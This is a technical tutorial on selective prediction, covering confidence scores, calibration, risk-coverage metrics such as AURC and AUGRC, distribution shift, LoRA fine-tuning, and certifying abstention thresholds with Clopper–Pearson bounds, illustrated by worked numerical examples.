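# Selective prediction under distribution shift, and calibration after narrow fine-tuning

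## What abstention, coverage, risk and calibration mean

In selective prediction, a system returns a model's answer on some inputs and abstains, or withholds the answer, on the others. The idea goes back to machines that read printed characters. Worn type and noisy circuits made some characters hard to read, and Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, worked out when such a machine should name a character and when it should reject it. The same choice arises today with medical image classifiers and question-answering systems, where a person or a slower system usually handles the inputs the model leaves unanswered.

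Abstention raises a model's accuracy on the questions it answers by leaving others unanswered. In *Post-Abstention*, Varshney and Baral (2023) give the example of a model that is right on 70% of questions. When it can abstain, it answers 71% of them and is right on 85% of those. Out of 100 questions, it then gives about 60 correct answers instead of 70, so roughly 10 of the 29 answers it withholds would have been correct.

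Developers use existing data to decide which predictions a model should withhold. Later, the inputs may stop resembling those data, which is called distribution shift. The model may also change if someone trains it further on one narrow field.

### Predictor, confidence score, threshold

A predictor maps an input x to an answer f(x). The system also computes a confidence score g(x), which it uses to rank its answers from most to least trustworthy. It returns f(x) if g(x) is at least a threshold τ and abstains otherwise.

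The usual confidence score is the top probability. A classifier computes one raw score per class, its logits z₁ to z_K, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities: p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k). The class with the largest probability becomes the answer, and that probability becomes the score. (Other scores exist, such as the gap between the two largest logits. A related method, conformal prediction, returns a set of answers in place of a single answer or none.)

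Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers. Selective risk is the error rate among the answered inputs. It equals the share of all inputs that the system answers wrongly, divided by coverage. The table lists ten invented answers, sorted by confidence score. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk when the threshold equals that row's score. The last column is used later.

| Answer | Confidence score | Right? | Coverage | Selective risk | Score cubed |
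|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | yes | 0.1 | 0 | 0.970 |
| 2 | 0.97 | yes | 0.2 | 0 | 0.913 |
| 3 | 0.95 | yes | 0.3 | 0 | 0.857 |
| 4 | 0.92 | no | 0.4 | 0.250 | 0.779 |
| 5 | 0.90 | yes | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.729 |
| 6 | 0.85 | yes | 0.6 | 0.167 | 0.614 |
| 7 | 0.80 | no | 0.7 | 0.286 | 0.512 |
| 8 | 0.70 | yes | 0.8 | 0.250 | 0.343 |
| 9 | 0.60 | no | 0.9 | 0.333 | 0.216 |
| 10 | 0.55 | no | 1.0 | 0.400 | 0.166 |

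With a threshold of 0.90, the system answers five questions and gets one wrong, so coverage is 0.5 and selective risk is 0.2. Raising the threshold to 0.95 lowers the risk to zero and the coverage to 0.3. Plotting risk (fifth column) against coverage (fourth column) gives the risk-coverage curve. Risk tends to rise with coverage, but not at every step. It falls between coverage 0.4 and 0.6 because, after a wrong answer, the next two answers in order of confidence are right.

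The area under the curve (AURC) is here the average of the ten selective risks, 0.189. Lower is better, but this predictor cannot reach zero because only six of its ten answers are right. Even an ideal ordering, with those six ranked first, includes errors above coverage 0.6 and gives an AURC of 0.113. The difference, about 0.076, comes entirely from the ranking.

### Where to put the threshold: Chow's rule

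Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty c, an abstention carries a penalty d, and a right answer carries none. If an answer is right with probability p, its expected penalty is (1 − p)c. Answering therefore has a lower expected penalty than abstaining exactly when (1 − p)c < d, that is, when p > 1 − d/c. With c = 10 and d = 1, the cut-off is 0.9. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives this rule with c = 1 and lets d vary from input to input, so the cut-off can vary too.

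*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) shows that the optimum system's error rate can be calculated directly from its rejection rate as a function of the threshold. This result holds because the p in the formulas is the true probability, but a real system has only the model's estimate of it.

Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.9, or slightly more, to its answers on a group of questions but gets only 70% of them right. If the penalty is 10 for a wrong answer and 1 for abstaining, the model's confidence implies an expected penalty of about 0.1 × 10 = 1 per answer, the same as abstaining. The actual average is 0.3 × 10 = 3, so answering 100 such questions brings a total penalty of 300, compared with 100 for abstaining on all of them.

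The ten answers in the table have the same defect. At the threshold of 0.9, the system's total penalty is 15, with 10 for its one error and 5 for its five abstentions. (Answer 5 is exactly at the threshold, where Chow's rule allows either choice.) A system that always abstained would have a penalty of 10. A threshold of 0.95 gives the lowest penalty, 7, but the rule does not select it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* makes the general point that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections once the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports an advantage for this on remote-sensing images.

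Developers often can't put a number on how bad an abstention is compared with an error. They may instead set a target for selective risk and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize selective risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that both problems have the same form of solution as Chow's. The system accepts inputs whose conditional risk is below a cut-off and rejects those above it. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, conditional risk is the probability that the answer is wrong. If many inputs lie exactly on the cut-off, the system may have to accept a random portion of them.

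A target selective risk of 5% is an average over the answered inputs, so the best rule can accept some inputs whose own risk is above 5%, as long as safer ones offset them. The proof assumes that the true distribution is known, but it shows that a confidence score only has to rank inputs correctly by risk. Franc and colleagues call any score that preserves this order a proper uncertainty score. Labelled data can then be used to set the cut-off.

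### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are right. Calibration matters even when no threshold is involved. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) describes a patient with a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. The prediction "no cancer" will probably be right, but knowing the 30% risk might change the patient's care.

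The common measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, ECE. One sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − mean confidence_b|

The top five answers in the table have a mean confidence of 0.946 and an accuracy of 0.8, a gap of 0.146. The bottom five have a mean confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.4, a gap of 0.30. With these two groups as bins, the ECE is 0.223. Bins of width 0.1 over the same ten answers give 0.283. ECEs are therefore hard to compare unless their binning is reported. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026), for example, specifies 15 bins of equal width.

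Temperature scaling is the standard way to correct miscalibration. It divides every logit by one positive number T before the softmax. A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, which lowers the top one, and a T below 1 does the opposite. The largest logit stays the largest, so the model's answers do not change. The ultrasound audit follows the usual procedure of fitting a single T for each trained model on a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training (here 5% of the data). The chosen T minimises the negative log-likelihood, the average of −log of the probability given to the true class, on that set.

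### Ranking is a different property

The last column of the table replaces each confidence score with its cube. Cubing is strictly increasing, so the answers keep their order, and the coverage, selective risk and AURC do not change. The ECE, computed over the same two groups of five, drops from 0.223 to 0.040.

Only answers 1 and 2 now exceed Chow's cut-off of 0.9, which reduces the total loss from 15 to 8, close to the minimum of 7. The choice to cube the scores relied on knowing the ten outcomes, so new data may not show quite the same improvement. A developer who works from a target risk would gain nothing from cubing the scores and would have to lower the threshold from 0.90 to 0.729.

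A model can also be calibrated without ranking its good answers above its bad ones. Fisch and colleagues mention a predictor that outputs the overall base rate for everyone. A model that assigned 0.6 to each of the ten answers would have an ECE of zero, but no threshold could separate its good answers from its bad ones.

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) note in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* that uniform overconfidence doesn't change the ranking of answers, but overconfidence on only some inputs damages it, which matters when inputs shift. Suppose a system gives familiar questions a score of 0.8 and gets 80% of them right, but gives unfamiliar ones 0.9 and gets half right. The worse answers then rank above the better ones, and no increasing function of the score can fix this, because it would have to distinguish between the two groups.

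With two classes, temperature scaling is a strictly increasing change of the confidence score. The top probability is 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/T)), where Δ is the gap between the two logits, so a larger gap means a higher probability at every temperature. With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give an example with logits (−2, −3, −3) for one input and (0, −0.1, −3) for another. Their top probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512 at T = 1, but 0.411 and 0.428 at T = 3. The first input loses more confidence because both of its moderately weak alternatives gain weight as T rises, while the second input's main alternative was already almost level with the top class and had little left to gain. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks*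 (2025) has a four-class example in which the order of three images by confidence is different at each of the temperatures 0.3, 1 and 3.

How much this matters in practice is not quite settled. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps need finely tuned logits, since two inputs change order only at isolated temperatures. That argument seems weak, because going from T = 1 to a fitted T of 3 passes every crossing point in between. Their experiment is better evidence. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, temperature scaling improved ECE for all three networks they tried and left risk-coverage performance largely unchanged. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024), however, multiplies the logits of an optimal classifier for a four-class toy problem by various constants and gets different risk-coverage curves from the same answers, so one could make a softmax-based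 score look better or worse at will. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) uses this effect by choosing the T that minimises AURC, regardless of what that does to calibration. The ultrasound audit reports AURC both before and after scaling, which takes little extra work and is probably sensible.

Some recalibration methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning replaces all scores within an interval with one value, which erases their order. Rabanser and Papernot therefore advise against using it for selective prediction.

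### Kinds of shift

In the mildest case, called covariate shift, the inputs are new but the labelling rule stays the same. Rabanser and Papernot use Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital system than the training images. What counts as a tumour does not depend on the hospital, so the true probabilities would stay calibrated, but the model's estimates may be poor on images unlike any it was trained on.

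When the class frequencies change (label shift), even probabilities that used to be exactly right become wrong. For example, an influenza classifier might be built on patients half of whom had influenza, then used in a summer when one patient in ten has it, with the same symptoms as before. An answer of "influenza" at 0.9 used to mean odds of 9:1. The prior odds have fallen from 1:1 to 1:9, so the correct odds are now 1:1 and the correct probability is 0.5. For an answer of "no influenza" at 0.8, the correct odds rise from 4:1 to 36:1, a probability of 0.97. The ranking is therefore wrong as well as the calibration, because the answer given at 0.8 is now more likely to be correct than the one given at 0.9.

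New classes are a harder problem. A skin-lesion classifier with the labels "mole" and "melanoma" will be used on some lesions that are neither. Both labels are wrong for those lesions, but the two probabilities still sum to one, and the top one may be high.

The answer options can also change while the questions stay the same. Expanding a multiple-choice test from four options to ten lowers the accuracy of blind guessing from 25% to 10% and spreads the softmax over more options. A threshold set on the four-option version is then applied to a different quantity. If the new list omits the correct option, the problem is the same as when a new class appears.

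In deployment, users ask some questions that the training data covers and some that it doesn't, so Kamath and colleagues test on a mixture, half from the training distribution and half from another dataset.

### What narrow fine-tuning and LoRA do to a model

In all these cases the data change while the model stays fixed, whereas narrow fine-tuning changes the model itself. It continues training a general pretrained model on data from one task or field, adjusting the weights so that the training answers become more probable. The question-answering model of Kamath and colleagues is a small example. It is BERT, a general language model, trained for two further passes over SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. For this model, data like SQuAD are in-domain and everything else is out-of-domain.

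Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a d × k weight matrix W, it trains a d × r matrix B and an r × k matrix A, where r is small, and the model computes with W + BA, usually with BA multiplied by a constant. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4% as many. B normally starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. Removing the addition after training restores that model.

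LoRA leaves the original weights fixed, but it can still change the model's behaviour on any input. The product BA acts on every input that passes through the layer, including inputs from fields absent from the fine-tuning data, so logits and confidence scores can change there too. A threshold of 0.9 fitted before the update is stale afterwards, because the new model may give a score of 0.9 to different answers. Experiments are needed to measure how far the scores move out-of-domain, since LoRA's construction alone doesn't determine this.

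### What abstention is not

A selective predictor should abstain when its answer would be wrong. Kamath and colleagues distinguish this from two similar tasks.

Outlier detection aims to identify inputs that do not come from the training distribution. Abstaining on all of them would be too cautious, they argue, because question-answering models answer many out-of-domain questions correctly. It would also miss the errors models make on inputs from the training distribution. An outlier detector and a good confidence score agree fully only in special cases, such as when inputs come from a new class and are therefore both unfamiliar and misclassified.

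The other task is to recognise questions that cannot be answered from the material provided. SQuAD 2.0 includes such questions, whose answers are not in the accompanying passage. A better model would correctly answer many of the questions that a weaker model ordinarily abstains on, but it could not answer these from the passage. Systems for SQuAD 2.0 also treat "no answer" as a possible output, so it is a prediction that has its own confidence score and can be wrong. All the questions in Kamath and colleagues' experiments had answers, so every abstention there reflects a limit of the model.

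## Choosing a confidence score and measuring how well it ranks errors

Any number can serve as a confidence score if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The table lists the usual choices, where z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎ are the two largest logits and p_j is the probability of class j.

| Score | Formula or procedure | Extra cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | max p_j | none | probabilities |
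| Logit margin | z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎ | none | logits, or the top two log-probabilities |
| Negative entropy | Σ p_j log p_j | none | all probabilities |
| Dropout average | average p over M runs with random units switched off, then take the top probability or entropy | M runs per input | the network itself |
| Ensemble average | the same, over M separately trained models | M trainings, M runs per input | training pipeline |
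| Agreement | sample k answers and take the share that match the commonest | k answers per input | text only |
| Stated confidence | ask the model for a percentage | a few words | text only |
| Error predictor | train a classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones | one small model | labelled answers, often internal features |
| Likelihood ratio | compare an input's distance to past right and past wrong answers | a distance search or class statistics | internal features, labelled data |

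### Scores from a single run

Top probability, margin and entropy can rank the same two inputs differently. Suppose a classifier gives two classes 0.5 each on one input, and on another gives 0.5 to one class and 0.125 to each of four others. The top probability is 0.5 for both. Entropy is 0.69 for the first input and 1.39 for the second, so an entropy score ranks the first as more confident. The margin between the top two logits is 0 for the first and 1.39 for the second, so a margin score ranks the second as more confident. If the probabilities are accurate, the top answer is right half the time on both inputs, so they should be tied. Entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread, which doesn't affect whether the top answer is right.

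The margin has an advantage when the probabilities are inaccurate. Dividing all logits by a temperature divides every margin by the same number, so their order doesn't change. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* proposed margin scores, which need no training, partly for this reason.

Generated text complicates all three, because the model produces a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) and someone must decide how to combine them. Simply multiplying them penalises long answers. Rabanser and Papernot avoid the problem by testing Gemma 3, an open language model from Google, on multiple-choice questions and using only the probability of the first answer token. They note that researchers have not settled on a method for longer outputs.

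### Scores from several runs or from the model's words

Averaging over an ensemble can rank two answers differently even when a single model gives them the same confidence. Suppose five two-class models all give "cat" 0.9 on one image, while on another three give "cat" 0.9 and two give "dog" 0.9. The averages for "cat" are 0.9 and 0.58. On CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot found that ensembles of five networks came closer to the ideal risk-coverage curve than single networks with or without temperature scaling. An ensemble of five LoRA fine-tuned copies of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 also improved ranking and calibration. Averaging with dropout needs only one set of weights, though each input still needs several runs.

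Agreement between sampled answers can be measured through a text-only interface. If seven of ten sampled answers are "Paris", the score is 0.7. With more samples, this share approaches the model's total probability of giving that answer in any wording, which is hard to compute directly. Agreement therefore cannot expose a mistake the model makes consistently. Longer answers also require a way to decide which ones mean the same thing.

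Stated confidence takes even less compute, but a model may use only a few round numbers. If it states 90% confidence for 60% of its answers, no threshold can separate those answers, and coverage jumps by 60 percentage points as the threshold passes 90%. Fine-tuning can also train a model to state its confidence.

### Scores from a second model

An error predictor learns from examples of the model's right and wrong answers. Kamath and colleagues trained one this way for SQuAD. The examples should come from outside the model's training data, because the model makes unusually few mistakes on the data it was trained on. Errors can be scarce even then, since a model with 95% accuracy makes only 50 errors in 1,000 labelled answers.

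To find out whether such a predictor adds anything, Rabanser and Papernot trained a small network on the 512 features from the next-to-last layer of an image classifier. They compared its squared error in predicting the classifier's mistakes with that of one minus the top probability. During training, the network's advantage hardly changed on CIFAR-10, but it grew on CIFAR-100 and grew more on a dataset of car models. With ensembles, the advantage was small on all three datasets. Squared error penalises poor calibration as well as poor ranking, so some of the advantage may come from better calibration. However, temperature-scaled networks showed the same pattern, which suggests that the features contain information about errors that the top probability lacks.

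A second model can also select inputs on which the stated probability is reliable, even if that probability is 0.5. Fisch and colleagues train such a selector on artificially distorted data so that it can handle new kinds of shift. They report 18–25% lower calibration error, averaged over coverage levels, than selection by confidence.

A second model can estimate confidence without access to the first model's internals. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026), a language model breaks a scientific claim into conditions, and a separate model estimates how strongly the evidence supports or contradicts each one. The confidence score is the largest gap between support and contradiction among the critical conditions. Accuracy varied little across six language models, while abstaining on low scores cut errors substantially at moderate coverage. Using the largest gap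 seems odd, though, because a verdict of "supported" requires support for every critical condition. A claim with one well-supported condition and one that barely passes gets a high score, even though the verdict is only as secure as the weaker condition.

### The likelihood-ratio rule

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, treat abstention as a statistical test. Let p_c be the distribution of inputs that the model answers correctly and p_w the distribution of those it gets wrong. For each input x, the system must decide which of the two x came from. It can make two mistakes, withholding a right answer or releasing a wrong one. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933, the best rule accepts x when

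p_c(x) / p_w(x) ≥ γ

for some cut-off γ. No other rule that withholds the same share of right answers releases fewer wrong ones.

An exchange argument shows why. If a rule accepts some inputs with a ratio of 2 and rejects others with a ratio of 5, we can improve it by swapping a group of each, where each group contains 1% of all right answers. The newly rejected group contains 0.5% of all wrong answers and the newly accepted group contains 0.2%, so the system releases fewer wrong answers and the same number of right ones. Such swaps remain possible until every accepted input has at least as high a ratio as every rejected one.

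By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is right equal the ratio times the model's overall odds of being right. A model with 80% accuracy has overall odds of 4:1, so a ratio of 5 gives odds of 20:1, or a probability of about 0.95, and a ratio of 0.25 gives even odds. Ranking answers by the ratio is therefore the same as ranking them by their probability of being right, and Chow's rule is still optimal. The new part is a way to estimate this ranking without relying on the softmax.

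Heng and Soh also use the ratio to show that the top probability is optimal when, for every input, it equals the chance that the prediction is right. Zero ECE is a much weaker condition, as the constant score of 0.6 in the previous section showed.

The estimate takes four steps:

1. Run the classifier on labelled training data and record each input's features, the numbers in its last or next-to-last layer.
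2. Sort the features into those of right answers and those of wrong answers.
3. For a new input, find the distance u to its k-th nearest neighbour among the right answers and the distance v among the wrong ones. The score is log v − log u. (If u = 0.5 and v = 1, it is 0.69.) In practice they average the log-distances over the k nearest neighbours, with k between 25 and 50.
4. Optionally, add the logit margin multiplied by a constant chosen on validation data.

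A second version replaces step 3 with Gaussian distributions. For each class, it fits one mean to the examples the model got right and another to those it got wrong. It then scores an input by the difference between its distance to the nearest "right" mean and its distance to the nearest "wrong" mean. The proofs that these scores are optimal assume unlimited data for the neighbour version and exactly Gaussian features for the second.

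Distribution shift weakens the argument further. In the theory, p_c and p_w describe whatever inputs the model receives in use, so the rule stays optimal under any shift. But the estimates come from the training data, so experiments are needed to check whether they still rank well on new inputs.

Heng and Soh tested this on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and on variants such as sketches and corrupted images. Each shifted test set mixes a variant with the original. They used CLIP, which matches images to written labels, and two ordinary classifiers, EVA and the older ResNet-50. The table gives average AURC multiplied by 100. Only figures in the same column are comparable, because the CLIP average covers seven test sets and the other two averages cover four each.

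| Score | CLIP | EVA | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 8.43 | 5.43 | 16.5 |
| Logit margin | 5.67 | 4.11 | 16.2 |
| Distance to training data only | 9.83 | 5.56 | 36.4 |
| Neighbour ratio | 5.89 | 4.31 | 25.3 |
| Gaussian ratio | 6.50 | 4.18 | 21.1 |
| Neighbour ratio + margin | 5.01 | 4.00 | 16.0 |
| Gaussian ratio + margin | 5.12 | 3.86 | 15.8 |

Separating right answers from wrong ones clearly improves on plain distance, but the case for it over the margin is weaker. Used alone, neither ratio beats the margin on any of the three averages, and both do much worse on ResNet-50. The combinations have the lowest averages, but most of their improvement over the top probability on CLIP and EVA comes from the margin, which requires nothing extra. On sketches with ResNet-50, the plain top probability beats every alternative (23.4, against 24.1 for the better combination).

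The differences were smaller on text. On shifted Amazon reviews, the top probability reached 13.9, the margin 14.1 and the best combination 13.6. The tables have no error bars, so gaps of this size may not be meaningful.

The neighbour combination needs fairly little labelled data. On CLIP and unshifted ImageNet, it reached 3.98 with all the labelled images, 4.17 with a tenth of them, and 4.81 with about one image per class, which is about the same as the margin alone (4.83). For a builder with access to logits, the margin and the top probability are sensible baselines, and a ratio score should have to beat both on the builder's own data.

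### Two models with equal accuracy and ECE

Suppose models A and B each give ten answers, with the confidence scores from the previous section, 0.99 down to 0.55. Model A is wrong on answers 5, 7, 9 and 10, and model B on answers 1, 7, 9 and 10. Both have an accuracy of 0.6. Each makes one error among its five most confident answers, and they make the same errors on the other five, so their ECEs are also equal under either of the previous section's binnings.

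The risk-coverage curves of models A and B differ at low coverage and are identical from coverage 0.5 onwards. Model A has zero selective risk up to coverage 0.4, while Model B's selective risk starts at 1 and is still 0.25 at coverage 0.4.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Best order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.164 | 0.372 | 0.113 | 0.400 |
| Excess AURC | 0.051 | 0.259 | 0 | 0.287 |
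| Normalised AURC | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0 | 1 |
| Error AUROC | 0.875 | 0.708 | 1 | 0.5 |

Excess AURC is AURC minus the AURC of the best possible order. Normalised AURC is excess AURC divided by the excess AURC of a random order. Error AUROC is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher score. Here, that is 21 of 24 pairs for A and 17 of 24 for B.

Model B's AURC is almost as bad as random, but its error AUROC is noticeably better than random, and a single answer causes this difference.

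### Criticism of AURC

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) shows that AURC is a weighted count of errors. Among N answers, an error at rank k adds 1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/N to the sum of selective risks, because the error stays in the accepted set at every later step. Model A's fifth-place error adds 0.85, and model B's first-place error adds 2.93. With 10,000 answers, an error ranked first counts about 14 times as much as one ranked in the middle.

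Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this weight is excessive. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, they found a case where one method had higher accuracy and better error AUROC than another but a worse AURC. A few high-confidence errors, out of the first method's 446, caused the worse AURC. The images in those few errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC was partly measuring faults in the test set.

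Their alternative uses generalised risk, which is selective risk without the division by coverage. The area under the new curve, AUGRC, is

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

where AUROC is the error AUROC and acc the accuracy. It equals half the probability that, of two answers drawn at random, both are wrong or the wrong one has the higher score. An error at the top now counts twice as much as one in the middle. Model A gets 0.11 and model B 0.15, between 0.08 for the best order and 0.20 for a random one. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them.

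They reject error AUROC as a complete measure because it does not account for accuracy, so a model's score can rise when it makes more errors that are easy to spot. AURC does have a natural interpretation, however, which Franc and colleagues give as the expected selective risk when coverage is chosen uniformly at random. Someone building a system that answers only the 5% of inputs it is most confident about has good reason to care about high-confidence errors, provided the labels on those inputs are correct.

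With any area metric, the method with the better score can also be worse at the coverage in use. In one experiment in *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), a method did better at coverages of 50–70% and worse at 80%, and still had the better area. AURC also counts a wrong drug dose the same as a misspelt drug name. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems with errors at the same ranks have the same AURC however harmful those errors are, and that AURC can favour the system whose errors do more harm. AUGRC has the same defect when answers are scored only as right or wrong, but its formula can use a harm value for each error instead.

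Conventions for computing AURC also differ. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) starts its curve at a coverage of 1/n and rescales the area, which makes its values slightly larger than usual. *ShiftGuard* (2026) averages over all orders of tied scores. Without a rule for ties, the AURC of stated confidences would depend on row order in the data file.

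### Why real curves fall short of the ideal

If a model has accuracy a, the best order gives zero risk up to coverage a and a risk of 1 − a/c at any higher coverage c. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the distance from this curve to five causes:

- labels that the input does not determine
- a model too weak to learn the best answers
- a score that ranks answers badly
- chance variation in a finite test set
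- imperfect training and distribution shift

Their experiments support the list. Noisier labels, smaller networks and stronger image corruption all moved the curves away from the ideal.

The paper's theorem that the sum of these terms bounds the gap is false as stated. Suppose a two-class model always answers 1. On half the inputs the true class is always 0, and on the other half the model is right 60% of the time, so its accuracy is 0.3. At coverage 0.3, a selector that accepts only inputs from the first half accepts only wrong answers, while the ideal selector accepts only correct ones, so the gap is 1. By the paper's definitions, the ranking term is 0.6 and the terms for label noise and model weakness are both zero. The causes are still a useful checklist, but the sum of their terms is not a proven bound on the gap.

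Excess AURC needs similar care because it depends on accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot report that on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the excess fell from 0.107 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to 0.082 for the 12-billion one, and conclude that capacity reduces the gap. But accuracy also rose, from 59.6% to 74.5%. Dividing each excess by −a ln a, the excess of a random order on a large test set with accuracy a, gives 0.35 for the smaller model and 0.37 for the larger. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, both come to 0.35. These figures provide no evidence that the larger model ranks its answers better.

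On the noisiest quarter of MMLU, the smaller model's excess was 0.316. A random ranking has an excess of −a ln a, where a is accuracy, and this never exceeds 0.368. The model's ranking was therefore at least 86% of the way from ideal to random, whatever its accuracy.

### Coverage at a fixed risk

A builder who has a target for selective risk can compare scores by the coverage each one allows at that target. With a target of 20%, models A and B can both answer 60% of the questions. With a target of 10%, model A can answer 40% and model B none. With only ten answers, one different outcome could change any of these figures, so a threshold chosen this way may not meet its target on new data. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, reports coverage over a range of targets and checks on separate data that the risk stays within bounds.

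## Setting a threshold that keeps errors below a target

If a system gets 8 of 200 calibration answers wrong, its observed selective risk is 4%, but its true selective risk could easily be 6%. To keep errors below a target, a builder needs an upper bound on the true risk that accounts for sampling error. A threshold is certified if its bound is below the target.

### The procedure

1. Choose a target risk α and a failure probability δ, which is the permitted chance of ending up with a threshold that misses the target.
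2. Hold out a calibration set that played no part in training the model or fitting the confidence score.
3. List candidate thresholds from strict to permissive, without looking at the calibration labels.
4. For the first candidate, count the calibration items it answers and the errors among them, and compute an upper bound on its selective risk.
5. If the bound is at or below α, move to the next candidate. Stop at the first one that fails and use the last one that passed. If the first candidate fails, abstain on everything.

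This is the fixed-sequence form of a method from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021). The table shows an invented run with δ = 0.1.

| Threshold | Answered | Errors | Observed risk | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 | 1 | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| 0.90 | 140 | 4 | 2.9% | 5.6% |
| 0.85 | 200 | 8 | 4.0% | 6.4% |
| 0.80 | 260 | 15 | 5.8% | 8.1% |

With a target of 7%, the procedure returns a threshold of 0.85. Someone who looked only at the observed risk would have chosen 0.80, where that risk is 5.8%. With a target of 5%, the procedure returns 0.95, and with a target of 4% it abstains on everything.

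The probability in this guarantee is over random draws of the calibration set. If many teams each collected their own set and followed these steps with δ = 0.1, on average at least 90% of them would get a threshold whose true selective risk is within the target, or would abstain on everything. Even with such a threshold, the error rate in a later batch of answers can exceed the target by chance.

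### The Clopper–Pearson bound

Suppose the system answers n calibration items and gets k wrong. If its true selective risk were b, the probability of k or fewer errors would be

Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) b^j (1 − b)^{n−j}

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items out of n. The larger b is, the less likely so few errors become. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound is the value of b at which this probability has fallen to δ. *COIN* (2025), a method for selective question answering, uses this bound and traces it to Clopper and Pearson's paper of 1934.

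With no errors, the sum reduces to (1 − b)^n. For a 5% target and δ = 0.1, the system therefore needs 0.95^n ≤ 0.1. Since 0.95^44 is 0.105 and 0.95^45 is 0.099, 45 answered items are the fewest that can certify a 5% risk. Each error raises the requirement:

| Errors | Fewest answered items that certify 5% | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 105 | 1.9% |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7% |
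| 8 | 258 | 3.1% |

For 8 errors in 200 answers, the bound is 6.4%, which certifies a target of 7% or 10% but not 5% or 6%. One can reach the same decisions without solving for b by setting b to the target and checking whether the probability of 8 or fewer errors is at most δ. A system with a true risk of 5% would make 8 or fewer errors in 200 answers about 33% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the risk is below 5%. With a true risk of 7%, it would do so only 5.6% of the time.

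Simpler bounds can be much looser. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, also give one based on Hoeffding's inequality, k/n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For 8 errors in 200 answers it gives 11.6%, and it requires 461 error-free answers to certify 5%. They also prove that the binomial formula remains valid even though the number of answered items depends on chance, because given that number, the error count follows a binomial distribution whose rate is the true selective risk.

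### Why testing many thresholds needs a correction

Each test passes an unsafe threshold with probability at most δ. If a builder tests many thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes, the probability that it is unsafe can exceed δ.

Suppose every answer has just over a 5% chance of being wrong, whatever its score, so that no threshold meets a 5% target. We test three candidate thresholds, at which the model answers 45, 77 and 105 calibration items, and pass them if they produce at most 0, 1 and 2 errors respectively. Each threshold alone has a slightly less than 10% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is about 17.6%, even though the three share most of their data, and testing more thresholds would raise it.

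The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates and δ = 0.1, each test uses 0.005, so the chance of any wrong pass is at most 20 × 0.005 = 0.1. The builder can then use any candidate that passes.

Fixed-sequence testing doesn't require dividing δ among the candidates. To certify any unsafe candidate, meaning one whose true risk exceeds the target, the procedure must first certify the earliest unsafe one in the list, which happens with probability at most δ. In the example, the first unsafe candidate is the one with 45 answers. It fails the test about 90% of the time, and the procedure then stops before reaching the other two.

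This argument requires an order that doesn't depend on the calibration labels. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) uses the same test to decide when a reasoning model may stop reasoning early, and it fixes both the candidates and their order before seeing any label. (There, the fallback when no candidate passes is to let the model finish its reasoning.)

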